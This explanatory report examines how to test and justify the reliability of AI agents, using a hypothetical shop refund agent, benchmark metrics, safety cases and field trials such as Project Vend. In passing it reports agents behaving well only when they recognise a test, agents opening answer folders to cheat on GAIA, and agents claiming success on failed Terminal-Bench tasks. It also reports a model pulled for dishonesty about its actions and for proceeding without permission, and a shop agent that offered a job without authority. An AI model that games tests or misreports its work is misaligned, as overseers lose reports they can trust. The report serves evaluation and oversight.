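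When a is 1, b acts like a number of clean runs the tester has already seen. If the shop could justify a credit of 2,000 clean runs from the agent's record at a similar business, it would need only about 1,000 more to support its claim. That credit is hard to justify because Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of how similar two software products are, so a tester can't calculate how much of one product's record carries over to another. A developer's reputation adds little by itself. If ten out of ten earlier products met their targets, a tester who began with no opinion of the developer should give the eleventh an 11 in 12 chance of meeting its target, or about 92%.

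Prior evidence can't make the most demanding claims testable either. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the tester wants to show a median time to failure of a million hours and is willing to test for a thousand. The test can support that claim only if the tester more or less believes it before the test begins. For the refund agent, the gap between the reliability claimed and the testing available is much smaller, so a modest, well-supported prior could meaningfully reduce the testing needed.

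### Cheap runs in parallel

Agents can be tested much faster than cars on a road, because a tester can start a thousand copies at once. Butler and Finelli noted that systems that rarely receive inputs can also be tested faster than they are used. If a program gets ten inputs a second in use and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing it to the one-in-a-billion target would take over a million years. If it got only one input a month, the testing would take 16 days. They set such systems aside because their subject was real-time control, where inputs keep arriving quickly.

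The refund agent is closer to the slow system. Suppose that a simulated request takes two minutes and costs ten cents, and that the shop rents enough capacity for 1,000 copies:

| Claimed harm rate, at 95% confidence | Clean runs | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 6 minutes | $300 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 hour | $3,000 |
| Below 1 in a million | 3 million | 4 days | $300,000 |
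| Below 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 11 years | $300 million |

Agents are therefore easier to test for moderate failure rates than cars or flight computers are, and a seller has little excuse for offering only fifty demonstrations as proof. Checking the results soon costs more than running the tests. An employee would need 1,000 hours to check 30,000 runs, so the shop would have to use software that compares the payments and messages with the right answers. Each run also provides less evidence for its price than it seems to, because the formula assumes independent trials under the conditions the agent will meet.

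#### Tests that don't match the work

The shop's operational profile is the proportion of its requests that involve broken lamps, late parcels, gift cards, attempted fraud and so on. The formula applies only if the test requests are drawn at random from this profile. Suppose 1% of real requests come from people using stolen order numbers, and the agent pays half of them. It then takes five harmful actions per 1,000 requests. If the test designer never thought of stolen order numbers, the agent could pass three million runs without revealing the fault. A random sample of 3,000 requests from last month would contain about 30 of these attempts, enough to expose the fault.

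Reliability measured in one place may not hold in another. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same operating system is far more reliable at some sites than at others, and that engineers had no method for predicting one site's failure rate from another's. Even accurate figures from an agent vendor therefore describe reliability on the vendor's own mix of requests.

Random samples can easily miss rare types of request. A sample of 3,000 has a 55% chance of missing a type that makes up one request in 5,000. If the shop knows that a dangerous type exists and how common it is, it can test that type separately. For example, if the agent paid none of 59 test requests that used stolen order numbers, the shop could be 95% confident that it pays fewer than 5% of such requests. These make up 1% of all requests, so they would add at most 0.5 harmful actions per 1,000 requests. A random sample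 would need about 5,900 requests to include 59 of them. But fraudsters may change their methods once they learn that an agent pays the refunds, and last month's requests would not include the new methods.

#### Failures that occur together

Repeating a request adds little evidence about how an agent handles other requests. In METR's data, repeated runs of a task usually all succeed or all fail. If the shop runs 300 different requests ten times each, and each request always turns out the same way, 3,000 runs without a harmful action provide only as much evidence as 300. That supports a claim of fewer than one harmful action per 100 requests. The shop would learn more by running 3,000 different requests once each.

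Correlated errors also weaken the common proposal to have a second model check the first. Suppose the agent attempts a harmful action on one request in 100, and the checker misses one harmful action in 100. If their errors are independent, one request in 10,000 ends in harm. If half of the agent's harmful actions come from forged receipts that always fool the checker too, about one request in 200 ends in harm.

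Multiplying an agent's error rate by its checker's can give a joint failure rate that is wrong by a large factor, because the two may not fail independently. Butler and Finelli discussed this problem for aircraft that carry several versions of a program and let them vote. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 separately written versions of a program received a million test inputs and failed together much more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that one reason is that some inputs are harder than others, so a failure by one version makes a failure by another more likely. Two language models trained on similar text could easily share weaknesses in this way. Anyone who deploys an agent with a checker therefore has to test the two as one system.

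#### Agents that recognise a test

Unlike a flight computer, a language model may behave differently if it picks up clues that it is being tested, such as an implausible customer name or an empty order history. If the agent recognises 90% of the shop's test requests and always behaves well on those, only 300 of the 3,000 clean runs are evidence about real work. If it recognises all of them, the test provides no evidence, however many copies run.

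In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds that block further progress, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reported. The shop can take a simpler precaution by giving the agent live requests and holding every payment and message until an employee has checked it. At 10,000 requests a month, it would collect 3,000 in about nine days. This is slower than simulation, but the requests come from the true operational profile and contain no clues from a test designer.

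#### A model that changes after the test

A test result applies only to the version tested. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that the possible damage has no upper limit. Engineers regain confidence only by running the repaired program for a long time without a failure. An agent's vendor may replace the whole model, which is a much bigger change than a repair.

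A newer model isn't necessarily safer either. OpenAI abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after it did worse than its predecessor on tests of alignment, meaning how well a model keeps to what people want. The model was less honest about which actions it had taken and more inclined to go ahead without permission, according to an interview with OpenAI's head of safety systems quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. A shop that switched versions based on tests of the old one would have relied on evidence about a different agent. Because simulated tests are cheap to run in parallel, the shop can repeat them for every new version.

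### Safety cases

Testing can support the claim that the refund agent rarely pays the wrong person, but it would take a very large number of tests to support the claim that the agent discloses a customer's address less than once in a million requests. Where testing alone isn't enough, engineers usually use a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case states a claim, the argument for it and the evidence for the argument. A good one also lists its defeaters, the findings that would make the argument fail.

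For the refund agent, a short case might look like this:

| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Defeaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent does not disclose addresses | None of its tools returns an address | Inspection of each tool's code and output | Delivery notes on an order contain the address |
| No customer receives more than $200 without approval | The payment software enforces the limit, whatever the model requests | Inspection and tests of the payment software | The agent can split one refund into several payments |
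| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests leads to a harmful action | The agent did no harm on a random sample of real requests | 3,000 clean runs, which two employees checked | The mix of requests changes, the employees missed errors, or the vendor updates the model |

The first two claims depend on ordinary software that an engineer can read, so they don't need millions of test runs. Johnson and Butler recommended this kind of design for aircraft in *Design for Validation*, arguing that engineers can accurately analyse a system's reliability only if it has few interacting components and they interact in simple ways. A language model is neither simple nor easy to inspect, but a shop can design its system so that its most serious claims don't depend on one.

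A safety case is still no more certain than its evidence. If the shop is 95% confident in each of the three claims, its confidence that all three hold could be as low as 85%. Doubts about the argument also limit how low the estimated risk can go. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the sample of requests was unrepresentative, and that the agent would then do harm on one request in 100. This adds an expected one harmful action per 10,000 requests, and more runs on the same sample would not reduce it.

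#### Safety cases for AI training

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI proposes to require structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives scores. Ideally the documents would amount to safety cases, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

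These guidelines covered training, not deployment, so a shop could not use them to decide when it may leave an agent alone. By November, OpenAI had gone further. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety cases as a process the company has introduced, and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use and again before public release. These are the company's accounts of its own procedures, and they don't establish how convincing its safety cases are.

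#### Arguments that only confirm

The people who write a safety case usually want the system to go into service, so they can easily collect evidence in its favour and stop looking. In 2006, fourteen people died when a Royal Air Force Nimrod was lost over Afghanistan. Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry found that the aircraft's safety case had become a paperwork exercise. Those responsible had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe.

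Such an attitude makes the refund agent's test easier to pass. An agent that averages one harmful action per 1,000 requests has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 runs without one. If the team may explain away one harmful action as a scoring error, the agent's chance of passing rises to 20%. If the team makes a small, useless change to the instructions after each failed test and starts again, the agent has a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. The safety case would then truthfully report 3,000 clean runs, so a reader would need the record of every test, including the abandoned ones, to judge it.

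OpenAI's guidelines offer some protection against this. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a member of another team must look for holes in the safety case and write a dissent, and the training team must respond to it. The head of safety, the chief scientist and a research leader can each veto the run, and auditors get enough access to check the evidence. The company must also have a plan ready to pause every affected run if someone finds a new problem that could invalidate the case, such as a security hole. However, everyone with a veto works for OpenAI and shares its interest in finishing the model.

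thezvi welcomed the list but doubted that completing it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. He also wanted OpenAI to count an attempt at misconduct as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. The shop should keep its records in the same way. If the payment limit blocks a $5,000 refund to an impostor, nobody loses any money, but the agent did try to pay it. The shop can credit the block to the payment software, but it can no longer call the agent's 3,000 runs clean.

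## Experiments that run agents repeatedly and vary the conditions

A clean record over 3,000 requests is good evidence that the refund agent rarely does harm. It doesn't show whether the agent would handle the same request the same way each time, cope with a misspelt message or a database fault, or recognise its own mistakes. Testers have to repeat tasks and change the conditions to find that out. Rabanser and colleagues did this with 15 models and published the results at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

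Researchers looked at how aviation, nuclear power, the car industry and process control treat reliability and found four dimensions that recur in all of them. They divided these into twelve metrics. Each metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Trajectory (distribution) | Whether runs use the same kinds of action equally often |
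| | Trajectory (sequence) | Whether runs take their actions in the same order |
| | Resource | How little cost, time and similar quantities vary between runs |
| Robustness | Fault | Accuracy kept when tools fail |
| | Environment | Accuracy kept when data formats and tool names change |
| | Prompt | Accuracy kept when the user words the request differently |
| Predictability | Calibration | Agreement between stated confidence and success rate |
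| | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher for successes than for failures |
| | Brier | How close confidence is to the outcome, run by run |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks on which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm severity | How mild the violations are when they happen |

### How the tests worked

Rabanser and colleagues tested the agents on two benchmarks. GAIA consists of questions that most people can answer, but that require an agent to browse the web, read files and reason in several steps. They used the 165 questions in its validation set. In τ-bench, the agent works for an airline's customer service desk while another model plays the customer, and software compares the final state of the airline's database with the correct one. This task is much closer to the refund agent's job. Another team had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues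 used the other 26. The agents appeared better calibrated on these, because a wrong answer key makes an agent that is right and confident look overconfident.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released the 15 models between March 2024 and May 2026. Each model attempted every task five times under normal conditions. The researchers also tested the models with reworded instructions, faulty tools and altered data formats. Where they could, they set the temperature, which controls the randomness in a model's choice of words, to zero. The remaining variation came from sources such as rounding differences on busy servers. Operators who use a higher temperature may get less consistent results.

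Each benchmark had a single scaffold, the software that gives the model its instructions and tools and runs the agent loop. The GAIA scaffold initially let agents cheat. According to the study's dashboard, Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, agents could open a folder containing the correct answers, and many found copies of the benchmark online. The researchers blocked both ways of cheating before producing the final results.

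A different scaffold could have changed the τ-bench results substantially. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on CORE-Bench, where they reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 95% of the 39 tasks in one scaffold and 51% in another. τ-bench scores therefore describe a model in one scaffold, and a shop that builds its own has to test the model in that scaffold.

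### Consistency

If p̂ is the share of a task's runs that succeed, the outcome consistency of an agent over T tasks is:

C = (1/T) × Σ (2p̂ − 1)²

A task scores 1 if its runs all succeed or all fail, and 0 if they split evenly. Agent A, which always solves the same 80% of tasks, scores 1.00. Agent B, which has an 80% chance of solving each task, scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)², or 0.36. An agent that fails every task also scores 1.00, so the metric is only useful alongside accuracy.

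With only five runs, the score comes out too high on average, because a few runs can agree by luck. Agent B would average 0.49 instead of 0.36, and an agent whose every result was a coin toss would average 0.20 instead of 0. Replacing the score C with (5C − 1)/4 removes this bias. Rabanser and colleagues did not apply a correction because they wanted to describe the runs they had observed, but an operator who wants to predict future runs should apply one.

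An earlier version of the paper miscalculated this metric. It gave a task zero whenever the five runs disagreed at all, so four successes out of five scored 0 instead of 0.36. The old scores were in effect the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed. Rabanser and colleagues reported in their essay on that version that these scores ranged from 30% to 75%, which means agents gave mixed results on 25% to 70% of tasks.

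With the corrected formula, the dashboard's overall scores for outcome consistency range from 0.55 to 0.87, or from 0.44 to 0.84 without the bias. Princeton University's *Consistency on GAIA* lists scores of 0.52 to 0.72 for twelve agents on that benchmark alone. An agent would score 0.64 if its outcome never varied on 55% of tasks and it had a 50% chance of success on each run of the rest. The least accurate agent on the dashboard, with 17% accuracy, scored 0.80 because it failed so consistently.

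Agents were more consistent in the kinds of action they took (0.77 to 0.90) than in the order they took them (0.58 to 0.78). The order can matter even if the result is correct. A refund agent that sometimes checks a customer's identity after paying is harder to audit and easier to defraud. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs.

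### Robustness

Robustness compares an agent's accuracy under altered conditions with its normal accuracy, Acc₀:

R_fault = min(Acc_fault / Acc₀, 1)

R_prompt = min(Acc_para / Acc₀, 1)

Acc_fault is accuracy when tools fail, and Acc_para is accuracy on paraphrased instructions. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.90.

For the prompt test, OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrote each task five times in the style of real users, with typing errors, abbreviations and fragments. One question about the population of the French capital became "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower? (most recent census)". The dashboard's scores, which compare accuracy on the rewritten tasks with accuracy on the originals, range from 0.76 to 0.96. At those ratios, a refund agent that gets 90% of neatly worded requests right would get between 68% and 86% right when they are worded like this. Most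 leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues attribute the difference to the few valid actions an airline agent can choose from, whereas a slight misreading of a GAIA question can start a different web search.

Agents coped much better with faulty tools, and eight of the 15 scored 1.00, but the test was mild. Each tool call had a 20% chance of a fault, such as a timeout or a server error. In the pseudocode that Rabanser and colleagues published, however, the test software retries a failed call up to three times, with chances of success of 30%, 50% and 70% in turn. About 10.5% of faults would get past all three retries, so the agent would see an error on about 2% of its calls. An agent that made 20 calls would have a 35% chance of seeing any errors. High scores on this test therefore don't show that an agent can cope when the order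 database is down for an hour.

The environment test renamed fields, changed date formats and rearranged the data that tools returned. Scores ranged from 0.82 to 1.00. Rabanser and colleagues excluded deliberate attacks from all these tests, so a high robustness score is no evidence that an agent can resist fraud.

### Predictability

After each task, the agent rated its confidence in its own work from 0 to 100. To measure calibration, the researchers sorted the N runs into groups by stated confidence and calculated:

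P_cal = 1 − Σ (n_b / N) × |ȳ_b − c̄_b|

Group b contains n_b runs, with an average confidence of c̄_b and a success rate of ȳ_b. An agent scores 1 if its success rate matches its stated confidence at every level, for example if it succeeds on 80% of the runs where it states 80% confidence.

To measure discrimination, the researchers paired every success with every failure and counted the pairs in which the success had the higher confidence:

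P_AUROC = (pairs in which the success has higher confidence) / (n_succ × n_fail)

Here n_succ and n_fail are the numbers of successes and failures. Random confidence scores would give about 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

Discrimination matters more to a shop that wants to check only the doubtful cases. An agent that is right 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help find its mistakes. Suppose the refund agent gets 1,000 of 10,000 requests wrong, and the shop checks the 2,000 with the lowest confidence. If the confidence scores are random, the shop would catch about 200 of the mistakes. At a discrimination of 0.75, the best on the dashboard, it would catch about 500, if confidence follows similar bell curves for successes and failures. The most accurate agent on the dashboard scored only 0.54, at which the shop would catch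 about 240.

Calibration has improved in recent models, especially Anthropic's, and scores on the dashboard range from 0.36 to 0.93. But higher accuracy alone can produce some of this improvement. An agent that always states 90% confidence gets a calibration score of 0.60 if it is right half the time and 0.90 if it is right 80% of the time. Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident on GAIA, so stated confidence has also changed in at least one case.

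Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Even on τ-bench, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did better than chance, and only modestly, when their confidence was used to decide which tasks to leave out. All the models were severely overconfident on τ-bench, although the newer Claude models were less so.

Nadgir and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the ICML paper, found the opposite error, underconfidence, on CORE-Bench. They ran five OpenAI models five times each and asked for confidence ratings in a similar way. The agents succeeded in 93% of runs, but their average confidence was 32%. Confidence varied with the number of errors that tools had returned during the run, which was unrelated to final success. None of the five agents' confidence ratings distinguished successes from failures better than random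 guessing.

An agent's stated confidence can therefore be far too high on one kind of work and far too low on another. A shop that wants an employee to handle refunds when the agent's confidence is low has to first check that the confidence ratings distinguish good decisions from bad ones, then set the threshold using its own requests.

### Safety, and why it stays out of the average

GPT-4o also acted as a judge. It read the record of each run, looked for broken rules and rated how serious the errors were. On τ-bench the rules covered unauthorised changes, incorrect amounts, identity checks and customers who press for exceptions. Compliance is the share of tasks without a violation. Harm severity depends only on the tasks with one:

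S_harm = 1 − (average of w over tasks with a violation)

The weight w is 0.25 if the worst violation in a task is low-severity, 0.5 if it is medium and 1 if it is high. An agent with only low-severity violations therefore scores 0.75, however many there are.

Compliance on the dashboard ranges from 0.67 to 0.99, and recent leading models break far fewer rules than older ones. The most common violation on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund, which is what the shop has to worry about. Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low to moderate in severity, but the median agent on the dashboard has a harm severity score of 0.47. That means an average severity weight of 0.53, slightly worse than medium.

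The weights may also be a poor fit for the shop. Under the judge's instructions, exposing personal data scores 6 to 8 on a ten-point scale, and the researchers count scores above 5.5 and up to 8 as medium. Disclosing a customer's address would therefore usually count half as much as the worst violations, even though it can't be undone.

The judge's accuracy is unknown because Rabanser and colleagues left validation against human ratings for future work. A reviewer of the earlier version on PREreview, a preprint review site, raised the same concern. The judge, GPT-4o, dates from 2024 and is much less capable than the newest models it judged. If it missed half of all violations, the true score for a model with a reported compliance score of 0.94 would be 0.88. Even with a perfect judge, there are too few tasks to measure low violation rates. If a model broke no rule on any of the 26 airline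 tasks, and repeated runs of a task usually went the same way, its true violation rate could still be as high as 11%. These scores can show that one model breaks rules far more often than another, but they can't support a claim of one harmful action per 1,000 requests.

Rabanser and colleagues combine the two safety metrics into a score of 1 minus the product of the violation rate and the average weight. The overall reliability score excludes this safety score and averages the other three dimensions equally, using the Brier metric for predictability. Suppose an agent scores 0.80 on each of those three dimensions and does catastrophic harm on one request in 100. Because the other 99 requests are harmless, its safety score is 1 − 0.01 × 1, or 0.99, and including it would raise the overall score from 0.80 to about 0.85 despite the catastrophic harm. Rabanser and colleagues recommend treating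 safety as a separate constraint that an agent has to meet.

An agent that commits a minor violation on one request in 25 also gets a safety score of 0.99. To tell the two agents apart, the shop would need to look at compliance and harm severity separately. It would learn more from reading the worst violations.

### Repeated runs of newer models

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models than the ICML paper, whose newest model appeared in May 2026. It used Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks on which each run ends in a pass, a partial score or a fail. Five agents each attempted the same 50 tasks five times. The result changed category between runs on 18% of tasks for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 22% for Claude Opus 5, 24% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, 28% for Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and 46% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

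These percentages vary between sets of runs. In a separate set under the same settings, Claude Sonnet 4.6's result changed on only 25% of 87 tasks, which included the 50 tested here. At that rate, about 13 of the 50 would have varied, but 23 did, so a gap of 20 percentage points between two agents could easily be noise. Five runs are also too few to catch rare failures reliably. A task that fails once in 20 attempts will pass all five runs 77% of the time, so tasks that look stable in this test are not necessarily safe to repeat thousands of times.

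Still, the variation matters in practice. In the larger set of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 of them every time. A company that chose tasks for unsupervised use after one successful run of each could easily have included some of the 12 that the model sometimes failed.

Sediqin and colleagues also examined results from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of 66 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a computer. The table orders the agents by how many tasks they passed on their first recorded run.

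| Model | Terminal-Bench tasks passed | Results that varied on Terminal-Bench | Results that varied on Agents' Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47 of 66 | 27% | 38% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 43 of 66 | 42% | Not tested |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 37 of 66 | 30% | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 5 | 34 of 66 | 36% | 22% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19 of 66 | 42% | 18% |

Of the three models with results on both benchmarks, Claude Opus 5.5 was the steadiest on Terminal-Bench and the least steady on Agents' Last Exam, while GPT-5.6 Sol was the reverse. With so few tasks, the order on either benchmark could be due to chance, and the Terminal-Bench runs came from a public leaderboard where each entrant chose its own scaffold. Neither benchmark is a good basis for a shop to choose the steadiest model for refunds.

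#### Passes that don't hold up

A repeated pass can still be misleading. Sediqin and colleagues re-ran each benchmark's grading software, checked whether the agent had worked out its answer or just written one down, and compared its final message with the actual result. Of 84 recorded passes on Agents' Last Exam, 19 (23%) satisfied all three checks and were stable over five runs. On Terminal-Bench, 76 of 180 (42%) did, and instability was the main reason for rejection.

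The standard is strict and rejects any pass that could not be re-graded offline. Without those cases, the figure for Agents' Last Exam rises to 26%. Some checks also used GPT-5.5 as a judge, but fixed rules alone account for 77% of the rejections on Agents' Last Exam and 87% on Terminal-Bench.

The comparison with final messages matters most for unsupervised work. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol reported success on 63% of the tasks it had failed. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol did so on 31% of its failed tasks, and Claude Opus 5.5 on 25%. Sediqin and colleagues can't tell whether an agent had any sign that its report was false, but an operator has to check the report either way. If the refund agent reports that it has paid a customer, the shop should confirm this in the payment records.

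### Whether reliability follows capability

Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of model releases, while overall reliability rose only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. According to Princeton University, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are noticeably more accurate than their predecessors, but no more reliable on GAIA.

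One objection to measuring reliability separately is that models will become reliable as they become more capable, so developers could just concentrate on accuracy. An agent with 100% accuracy is perfectly consistent, and it is perfectly calibrated if it always states full confidence.

In an appendix, Rabanser and colleagues reply that this matters little in practice, because current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep introducing harder benchmarks as the old ones become easy. Until accuracy is nearly perfect, two equally accurate agents can still differ as much as A and B do.

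The dashboard contains evidence for both sides. Across its 15 agents, the correlation between accuracy and overall reliability is 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Agents with ten percentage points more accuracy typically score about 0.03 higher on reliability. Similarly, in the small CORE-Bench sample, more accurate agents were more consistent, both in their results and in how much text they processed.

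However, some of this relationship is arithmetic. If an agent has the same chance of success on every task, its outcome consistency is 0 at 50% accuracy, 0.36 at 80%, 0.74 at 93% and 0.96 at 99%. The Brier metric also rises with accuracy. An agent that always states 90% confidence scores 0.59 at 50% accuracy and 0.83 at 80%, although its confidence is the same whether it succeeds or fails. Rabanser and colleagues designed their metrics so that accuracy would not automatically raise them, but above 50% accuracy these two don't fully achieve that. The strong correlation therefore supports the objection less than it appears to.

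Comparing agents with similar accuracy avoids most of this problem, and the evidence from that comparison supports Rabanser and colleagues. Three agents on the dashboard have accuracies between 79% and 80%, too close to choose between them on accuracy alone, but their discrimination ranges from 0.54 to 0.66 and their harm severity scores from 0.47 to 0.88. The agent whose confidence was least informative also had the mildest violations. A shop that leaves the agent entirely alone might prefer that one, while a shop that can check doubtful cases might prefer one of the other two.

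It is also uncertain how fast the gap will close. Rabanser and colleagues noted in their essay that if the earlier results continued in a straight line, agents would reach full reliability in three years. They reject that projection because they expect each tenfold reduction in unreliability to be as hard as the one before, but they present this as an expectation rather than a finding.

More capable models will probably be more reliable on average. But agents with equal accuracy can differ in reliability, and rankings change between benchmarks, so a new model's higher accuracy is not enough evidence to remove a reviewer. The shop would need to run its own requests, in customers' real wording, through the new model several times each and compare the results with its current model's.

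## Trials and surveys of agents doing real work

Software can score most benchmark tasks, but much of the work companies want to give agents has no answer key. A program can check whether a refund matches the policy, but it can't as easily judge whether a shop stocks the right goods or whether code is good enough to keep. Some researchers have therefore given agents real work and asked people to judge the results, while others have studied or surveyed companies that already use agents. These methods reveal failures and forms of supervision that benchmarks miss, but they can't measure how often rare harm occurs.

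### Claude as a shopkeeper

In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop was a refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices, ordered goods and answered customers on Slack. Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, restocked the shop and also acted as its wholesaler without telling Claudius.

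The shop lost money. Claudius was good at finding suppliers, and it refused orders for sensitive items. But when a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It sold metal cubes for less than they cost, and customers talked it into discounts and free goods. One employee questioned the point of a 25% staff discount when nearly all the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but it offered them again within days.

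Claudius could explain what was wrong with the discounts and still repeat the mistake, so an operator who plans to leave an agent alone can't treat its correct explanation of a problem as evidence that the problem is fixed.

A stranger failure began on 31 March. Claudius referred to a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist, and the next morning it claimed it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It later returned to normal, and Anthropic never established what triggered the episode. A test designer would be unlikely to think of this failure, and a few dozen short test conversations might never produce it. But observing one shop for one month can't show how often it would happen again.

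#### The second phase

Anthropic and Andon Labs then changed the tools, instructions and models, with Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5 running the shop. Anthropic's December report on this second phase, *Project Vend* (2025), describes a much better business. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared, and the shop opened branches in New York and London. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item and collect payment before ordering. Anthropic also told it to research prices and delivery times before quoting them, and considers this one of the most effective changes.

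A second agent, which acted as chief executive and was meant to impose financial discipline, was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the agent approved Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic notes that the two agents used the same underlying model and shared many of the same weaknesses.

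The trial can't show which change made the shop profitable, because Anthropic introduced several together and kept no unchanged shop for comparison. Part of the improvement may also have come from the customers, Anthropic's staff, who had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals.

People also prevented some of the worst outcomes. Claudius had no access to a payment interface, so it had to ask a person before every purchase. When the two agents were ready to agree a price in advance for a large quantity of onions, an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Another employee intervened when Claudius, without the authority to do so, offered someone a security job at $10 an hour, which was below California's minimum wage. The second phase's profits are therefore evidence of how an agent performs when a person checks its spending and colleagues read its messages. Anthropic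 concludes that the agents still needed a great deal of human support.

### Code that passes its tests

Automated tests make software easier to check than shopkeeping, but they can miss a lot. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real programming problems from open-source projects. An agent succeeds if its proposed code change, known as a pull request or PR, passes the project's tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examined whether the projects' maintainers would accept such changes. Four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*.

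The maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the test score, according to daily.dev's summary, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*. With a gap of that size, if an agent passed the tests on 50% of problems, maintainers would accept about 26% and reject about half of its passing changes. LeadDev puts the rejected share at half to two-thirds, depending on the model.

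Maintainers sometimes reject good code too, so a raw rejection rate would make the agents' code look worse than it is. METR therefore included human-written changes known to be good in the blind review, and used their acceptance rate to adjust the agents' scores. For example, if maintainers accept 70% of the good human changes and 35% of an agent's changes, the agent's adjusted score is 50% rather than 35%. METR found that roughly half of the passing changes would still be unacceptable after this adjustment.

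The reasons for rejection included poor code quality, damage to unrelated code and failure to do the main job. Untidy code mostly slows down the next programmer, whereas a change that breaks something else could affect customers. The Decoder reports that many rejections were for fundamental errors in function rather than style. The study therefore shows that passing tests is weak evidence that code works, but it doesn't show that all of the unacceptable changes, which were half of those that passed, would cause harm.

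METR does not claim to have found a fundamental limit on what agents can do. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and unlike human developers, they had no chance to revise their work in response to comments. Such revision might have made many of the changes acceptable. But the one-attempt result is more relevant to unsupervised use, because an agent whose code goes live after automated tests receives no comments either. Newer agents may well write more acceptable code, but higher test scores alone can't establish that, because the maintainers' verdicts cast doubt on the tests.

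#### A research trial and a software port

Research results are even harder for software to judge. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues had agents work on the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Checking whether the code runs would not reveal this kind of failure. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate.

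Agents have also completed a very large job. In July 2026 they ported Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, to the programming language Rust in 11 days. One engineer supervised them, so the port is evidence of how much work one person can direct, not of what agents can do unsupervised. A port is also unusually easy to check, because engineers can compare the new program's behaviour with the old one's. Agents that do research or decide what a shop should stock have no finished version to compare their work with.

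### What companies let their agents do

Trials like these involve a few agents that researchers chose. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) instead questioned people who build agents for real users. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and collected 306 survey responses, 86 of them about systems in production or in a pilot. Respondents could skip any question, so many results come from far fewer than 86 systems. The last column of the table shows how much each share could vary by chance if the respondents were a random sample.

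| Finding | Share | Respondents | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most ten steps before a person intervenes | 68% | 60 | 56–79% |
| Fewer than five steps before a person intervenes | 47% | 60 | 35–59% |
| People check whether outputs are correct | 74% | 31 | 57–86% |
| Another model judges outputs | 52% | 31 | 35–68% |
| Core technical performance is the top challenge | 38% | 29 | 23–56% |

Pan and colleagues recruited respondents through professional networks and events for agent developers, and acknowledge that this probably skewed the results. They also limited the main analysis to systems in use or close to it, which would exclude a company that had abandoned its agent after a serious failure. They present the study as evidence of how practitioners work, and advise against treating its percentages as fixed estimates.

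Pan and colleagues conclude that reliability is the main obstacle to developing agents, based on the 38% of respondents (11 of 29) who put the category containing it first. That category also included speed, scalability and limits on computing resources, so a team whose only problem was a slow voice agent could have chosen it. The interviews are better evidence that reliability is a serious concern, because the teams described specific difficulties with it.

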